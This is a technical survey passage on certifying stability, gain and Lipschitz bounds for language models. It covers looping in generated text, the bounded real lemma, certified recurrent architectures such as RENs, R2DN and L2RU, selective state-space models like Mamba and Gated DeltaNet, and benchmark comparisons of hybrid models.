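This requires |α| < 1, so it covers only machines that are stable on their own. A machine with α = 1.2 is unstable, but a controller with v = −0.5 stabilizes it if all the attention is on the latest state, because then x⁺ = 0.7x. If all the attention is on the state five steps earlier, the machine oscillates with growing amplitude. A certificate therefore has to bound the attention weights too. When the latest state always gets a weight of at least p, the same argument gives a factor of 1.7 − p, so any p above 0.7 is enough. Limits on the logits can provide such a bound.

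### Should text be stable?

A machine's controller is meant to return it to equilibrium. In text, the closest thing to an equilibrium is repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. On competition maths problems at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. As a model repeats itself, the probability it assigns to continuing the repetition grows, which is how an attracting cycle behaves. Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures mostly removed the loops but left the smaller models' answers longer than necessary.

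Generated text can also loop in meaning. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models that repeatedly paraphrased their own output settled into short cycles of paraphrases, and changing the prompt or switching models partway through disturbed these cycles only slightly.

Instability also doesn't seem to make answers worse. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose smooth loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared when Jones accounted for problem difficulty. So convergence looks like the wrong goal for text, and it would be better to certify narrower properties.

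One candidate is exact reproducibility over a limited length. Two runs produce the same text as long as every lead exceeds twice the largest logit error, and a program can check this during generation. Du and colleagues did something similar without the proof, recomputing the final logits in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the lead fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. Agreement between the two number formats rose by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model and the hardware, but the benefit disappeared when the hardware processed eight or more requests at once.

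Another guarantee is invariance, which means that the loop never leaves a permitted set. If a program can check the rule defining that set from the text, as it can for the syntax of a data format, the sampler can block every token that would break the rule, and the proof then needs no bound on the transformer.

Where no such check exists, one could try to bound the probability of an unwanted token at each step. If that probability is at most 10⁻⁶ in every permitted context, then the chance that an unwanted token appears within 10,000 tokens is at most 1%. This requires a bound on the logits that holds over all permitted contexts, which brings back the problem of bounding a complete forward pass, but it doesn't require an equilibrium, contraction or a limit on context length.

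## State-space and recurrent models with built-in gain bounds

A recurrent model processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Each new state depends on the previous one, so the model contains a feedback loop even when it isn't generating text. If the loop is linear, one can compute its gain exactly, and the result holds for texts of any length.

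### A linear layer and the bounded real lemma

A linear state-space layer updates a state x with an input u and produces an output y:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du,

where A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. Its gain is the largest ratio of ‖y‖ to ‖u‖ over all input signals of finite energy, starting from x = 0. The difference between two outputs is the layer's response to the difference between the inputs, so the gain is also the Lipschitz constant.

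The bounded real lemma turns the gain into a matrix inequality. If A is stable, the gain is below γ exactly when some positive definite matrix P satisfies

```
[ AᵀPA − P + CᵀC     AᵀPB + CᵀD          ]
[ BᵀPA + DᵀC         BᵀPB + DᵀD − γ²I    ]  ≺  0
```

where ≺ 0 means that all eigenvalues are negative. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) lists an equivalent form. The inequality implies that

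x⁺ᵀPx⁺ − xᵀPx ≤ γ²‖u‖² − ‖y‖²

at every step. One can think of xᵀPx as stored energy. Adding up n steps from x = 0 leaves only the final stored energy on the left, which can't be negative, so the total output energy is at most γ² times the total input energy. This works for every n, and the matrix has rows only for the coordinates of the state and the input, however long the text is. The converse, that P exists whenever the gain is below γ, is harder to prove, as *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) remarks of the continuous-time version. It means that the test loses nothing.

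Take the scalar layer x⁺ = 0.9x + u with y = x. A constant input of 1 drives the state towards 10, so the gain is at least 10. For the upper bound, choose P = 10. Multiplying out confirms that

10(x⁺)² − 10x² = 100u² − x² − 0.9(x − 10u)²,

and dropping the last term gives the energy inequality with γ = 10. No other P works at γ = 10. With x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1u, everything scales down by ten and the gain is 1. This second layer computes a running average of its inputs.

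### Building the bound into the parameters

Solving a semidefinite program after every training step would be slow. The alternative is to write the weights as functions of free parameters, chosen so that every parameter setting satisfies the bound. The scalar layer x⁺ = ax + bu, y = x has gain |b|/(1 − |a|), so one can set

a = tanh θ,  b = (1 − |a|) · tanh η.

The gain is then below 1 for all θ and η, and ordinary gradient descent can change both freely.

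The matrices A, B, C and D form one block matrix M that maps (x; u) to (x⁺; y). If M has norm at most 1, then ‖x⁺‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ ‖x‖² + ‖u‖², which is the energy inequality with P = I and γ = 1. Fixing P = I loses little generality, because the state can be rescaled without changing what the layer computes. In the running average, replacing x by s = √10 · x gives s⁺ = 0.9s + 0.316u and y = 0.316s. The matrix M with rows (0.9, 0.316) and (0.316, 0) has eigenvalues 1 and −0.1, so its norm is exactly 1.

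Revay, Wang and Manchester extended this approach to nonlinear models in 2021 with recurrent equilibrium networks, or RENs. A REN connects a linear system in feedback with a layer of scalar activation functions. The activations may depend on each other within a time step, so each step requires solving an equation. For example, a ReLU unit with v = 3 − 2·max(0, v) has the solution v = 1. The certificate combines a matrix P for the state with a slope constraint for each activation, as in LipSDP.

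RENs avoid the solver by starting from a matrix that is positive definite by construction and reading the weights off its blocks. A one-dimensional version shows how. Take any 2 × 2 matrix X, let H = XᵀX + εI for a small positive ε, and set

a = 2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂).

Because H is positive definite, |h₁₂| is less than √(h₁₁h₂₂), which is at most the average of h₁₁ and h₂₂. So |a| < 1 for every X, and x⁺ = ax is stable. The full construction also covers the activations and can enforce a chosen Lipschitz bound on the map from input sequences to output sequences. Revay and colleagues tested it on system identification (learning a model of a machine from measurements), with data that included vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft. They also used it to estimate hidden states and design controllers.

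In 2025, Barbara, Wang and Manchester proposed R2DN, which avoids the equation that recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) solve at each step. It connects a linear system with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. On three tasks, R2DN was about as accurate as RENs and trained and ran up to ten times faster.

R2DN relies on a Lipschitz bound, which carries less information than a slope constraint. In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.2φ(x), where φ has slopes between 0 and 1, the right side has slopes between −0.7 and 0.5, so any two runs approach each other. If we know only that φ has Lipschitz constant 1, we can only bound the slope by 1.7 in magnitude. But φ(x) equals (x + g(x))/2 for some g with Lipschitz constant 1, and substituting this gives −0.1x − 0.6g(x), whose slope is at most 0.7 in magnitude. For a single unit, an R2DN can therefore represent the same loop and certify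 it equally well. With many units, one Lipschitz bound for the whole network can still miss relations that separate slope constraints capture.

L2RU, by Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), is closer to the state-space models used for text. It stacks linear layers with a prescribed gain, with pointwise nonlinear functions between them. One of its two parameterizations covers all linear systems that have a given gain bound and as many inputs as outputs. The other is less general but faster. On a system-identification benchmark, L2RU was more accurate than existing state-space models and trained more steadily.

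All three designs were meant for control and system identification, and their models are far smaller than language models. Language modelling moved away from fixed linear dynamics because they did not work well enough. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) reports that the linear S4 models remained worse than transformers of similar size on natural language, even with some attention layers added.

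### Selective models

Mamba improved on S4 by letting each token choose how the state changes. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the Mamba-2 update as

h⁺ = αh + ΔBu,  y = Cᵀh,  with α = exp(ΔA),

where A is a negative number. The layer computes the step size Δ > 0 and the vectors B and C from the current token. A large Δ makes the state forget quickly and take in the new token, while a small Δ preserves the state. Models that adjust their recurrence in this way are called selective.

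The update now multiplies signals by each other, and such products have no global gain bound. If the state is zero and B and C depend linearly on the token, the output is ΔCᵀBu. At a fixed Δ, multiplying the token by ten then multiplies the output by a thousand. Normalizing the tokens first removes this growth.

The way Mamba converts continuous time into steps also affects the gain. Let A = −1 and write v for Bu. The textbook rule, called zero-order hold, gives

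h⁺ = e^(−Δ)h + (1 − e^(−Δ))v,

a weighted average of the old state and the new input. No coordinate of h can exceed the largest value that v has taken, whatever step sizes the tokens choose. But Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses Δ in place of 1 − e^(−Δ). With a constant v, the state then settles at Δ/(1 − e^(−Δ)) times v. The factor is 1.05 for Δ = 0.1 but 5.03 for Δ = 5, so a bound on the state requires an upper limit on Δ.

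Gated DeltaNet, which many hybrid models use, stores a matrix S. In the version that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained, each head updates it by

S⁺ = αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ,

where k is a key of length 1, v is a value, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The factor in brackets multiplies the direction of k by 1 − 2β, a number between −1 and 1, and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. So it never enlarges S. If α is at most 0.99, S can't exceed 100 times the length of the longest value. A small change in k, however, gets multiplied by whatever S contains, so the layer becomes more sensitive as its memory fills.

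*Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) handles selection by splitting the input into two signals, one that determines the matrices and one that drives the state. This is the parameter-varying description from the discussion of products. It proves, in continuous time, that the state stays bounded for every bounded driving input if B is bounded and a single energy function decays at a fixed minimum rate for all possible selections. This condition is stricter than necessary. In Mamba, a token can produce a Δ close to zero, which leaves the state nearly unchanged and violates the minimum rate, yet the weighted average above stays bounded for any Δ.

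Zubić and Scaramuzza also test passivity, which means the layer cannot produce more energy than it receives. Their continuous-time condition contains a zero block that forces Cᴴ, the conjugate transpose of C, to equal a fixed matrix times B for every selection. Nothing forces a trained model to satisfy this exactly if it computes B and C from separate weights. The discrete-time condition is less rigid and gives one matrix inequality per token. They penalized violations of this inequality while training a Mamba-based forecasting model. On seven datasets with four forecast horizons each, the penalty reduced the average violation by about 92% and raised the error by less than 0.018%. Forecasts from corrupted inputs did not improve. They note that the inequality applies to the recurrent core and does not certify the full network. Certifying even the core would require zero violations on all possible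 tokens.

### What the Lyapunov result proves

Halloran and colleagues prove that Mamba's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby states move apart, is never positive. The derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is exp(ΔA), where A is a diagonal matrix without positive entries and Δ is never negative. The diagonal entries of exp(ΔA) are therefore at most 1, and so are those of any product of these matrices. For a fixed sequence of tokens, two different starting states therefore never move further apart.

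They then conclude that small input changes do not cause exponentially growing deviations. This is right if only one token changes, because α, B and C are the same in both runs at all later tokens. But the changed token's immediate effect depends on the products above, and no constant bounds it for all inputs. If many tokens change, α, B and C differ at many steps, and the proof does not apply. The proof for outputs also uses the same C in both runs. In a deep model, a change in one layer alters the tokens that the next layer receives, so the later values of C change as well.

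An exponent of zero is also a weak guarantee. The accumulator h⁺ = h + u has exponent zero, but a constant input of 1 makes its state grow without limit. Two of its states that start 1 apart also stay 1 apart forever, although Halloran and colleagues state that nearby trajectories eventually converge to the same fixed point or cycle when the exponent is at most zero.

The experiments compare models' accuracy in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After fine-tuning in the 16-bit format BF16, the average difference was 0.18 percentage points for Mamba, 0.28 for the Pythia transformers and 0.33 for OpenELM. Without fine-tuning, Mamba had no advantage over Pythia in BF16, as the average differences were 0.48 and 0.41 points. Average accuracy is a coarse measure because answers that become correct can offset answers that become wrong.

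Rounding errors can still accumulate in a stable recurrence. If α is 0.999 and every step adds an error of the same size and sign, the state ends up wrong by about 1,000 times that error. Merrill and colleagues suspect that small numerical differences compound over the state updates in their fine-tuned hybrid model. Its scores fell sharply when they used compiled code to generate text, and storing the recurrent state in 32-bit precision brought the scores back to a similar level.

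### Stable state, finite gain and finite Lipschitz constant

State stability, finite gain and a finite Lipschitz constant are separate properties, as the small systems in the table show. Here, s is the logistic function.

| System | Do states converge under the same input? | Gain | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h⁺ = 0.5h + u, y = h | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| h⁺ = 0.5h + u², y = h | Yes | None | None |
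| h⁺ = 0.5h + s(u₁)u₂, y = h | Yes | At most 2 | None |
| h⁺ = h + u, y = h | No | None | None |
| h⁺ = 2h, y = u | No | 1 | 1 |

In the second system, a single pulse of size c produces an output of about 1.15c², so the ratio of output to input grows with c. Its Lyapunov exponent is still negative, because the distance between two states halves at every step. The third system has a gate, as selective models do. Its input term is the gated unit GLU from the discussion of products, which has a finite gain but no global Lipschitz constant. The last system's state explodes but never reaches the output, so a bound on the gain does not guarantee that the state stays bounded.

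### Memory and the Euclidean norm

The bounded real lemma measures signals in the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence, and a length-independent bound in that norm rules out some useful behaviour. Suppose a model must report after every token whether the number of 1s so far is even (+1) or odd (−1). Changing the first token flips all n outputs, so the output sequence changes by 2√n in the Euclidean norm while the input changes by a fixed amount. A model that performs this task at every length therefore cannot have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant independent of n. Neither can a model that reports its first token at every later step. Both tasks are compatible with a fixed constant in the largest-token norm.

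The scalar layer x⁺ = 0.9x + u satisfies its gain bound of 10 because each step multiplies the influence of earlier inputs by 0.9. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of a token's influence is left.

Recent recurrent models do better on counting tasks of this kind because their updates don't have to shrink the state in every direction. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-2 did no better than chance on synthetic arithmetic problems. Mamba-3 solved them almost perfectly by rotating parts of its state through an angle that depends on the token. For example, rotating by 180 degrees at every 1 tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The factor 2 in front of β in Gated DeltaNet similarly lets a token flip the sign of a stored direction. This ability seems to matter less on ordinary language benchmarks. Merrill and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet models with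 and without the factor and got nearly the same results.

### The largest certified language model

As of early December 2026, the largest language model trained under an enforced bound for the whole network appears to be the 145-million-parameter transformer of Newhouse and colleagues. No recurrent language model of comparable size seems to have been trained this way. One can also compute a finite bound from the weights of many models trained without one, but bounds like the earlier 10⁷⁰ have no practical use.

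For larger models, only partial results exist. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies local Lipschitz bounds for selected feed-forward sublayers of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. It states that nobody can currently prove that all blocks of a real transformer have a global Lipschitz constant of 1. Its theorem for the whole model bounds the error from replacing each block with an approximation, and takes the blocks' Lipschitz constants as given. If each of twelve blocks had a constant of 2 and an approximation error of 0.001, the theorem would bound the total error by about 4.1.

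### The cost of certification and the cost of dropping attention

A certified recurrent model would differ from an ordinary transformer in two ways, and it would be easy to blame the wrong one for a loss in quality. Merrill and colleagues measured the effect of attention alone. They trained models with the same data and settings and changed only how information moves between tokens. Their scores, in bits per byte, measure how well a model predicts the correct answers on a set of maths, code and general questions, and lower is better:

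| Architecture | Layers with attention | 190 million parameters | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention | 25% | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | 0% | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

(The actual parameter counts differ somewhat from these nominal sizes.) Removing attention altogether slightly improved the score with Gated DeltaNet but worsened it with Mamba-2 at the two larger sizes. Lahoti and colleagues found a similar result at 1.5 billion parameters, where the best Mamba-3 variant beat a transformer by 2.2 percentage points in average accuracy.

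Attention still helps when a model has to find details in a long text, because a state of fixed size can't store everything. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.2 on the long-context test RULER with 4,000 tokens, 23.8 with 16,000 and zero with 64,000. Olmo Hybrid, which has attention in a quarter of its layers, scored 92.7, 90.0 and 85.0 at the same lengths. Both models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but the data differed, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

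Mixing the two layer types seems to sacrifice very little performance. Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy as the transformer Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens, and it scored 76.9 against 70.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens when both used the same context-extension method. After fine-tuning, it did worse on some reasoning tasks. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 10.2% and Olmo 3 scored 20.4%, though the fine-tuning recipe had been developed for Olmo 3.

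Developers have since built much larger hybrids of this kind. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi's announcement. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear. Moonshot's release text, printed in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, gives a ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Certifying the model therefore still involves all the difficulties of attention, because one layer in four uses it.

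Certifying a bound seems to worsen a model's predictions considerably. The model that Newhouse and colleagues trained with a bound of 10 kept its attention layers, but its loss was 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary baseline. These losses are equivalent to choosing the next token from about 156 and 27 equally likely options, respectively. Their method also required changing the residual connections and removing normalization, so the bound may not account for all of the increase in loss.

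Nobody seems to have measured how much performance recurrent language models lose when a gain bound is built in. Linear layers are easy to certify but performed worse on text than selective layers, which are harder to certify because they contain products. A direct test would be to train the same Gated DeltaNet model twice, once with limits on the step sizes, keys and weights that guarantee a chosen bound in the largest-token norm, and once without.
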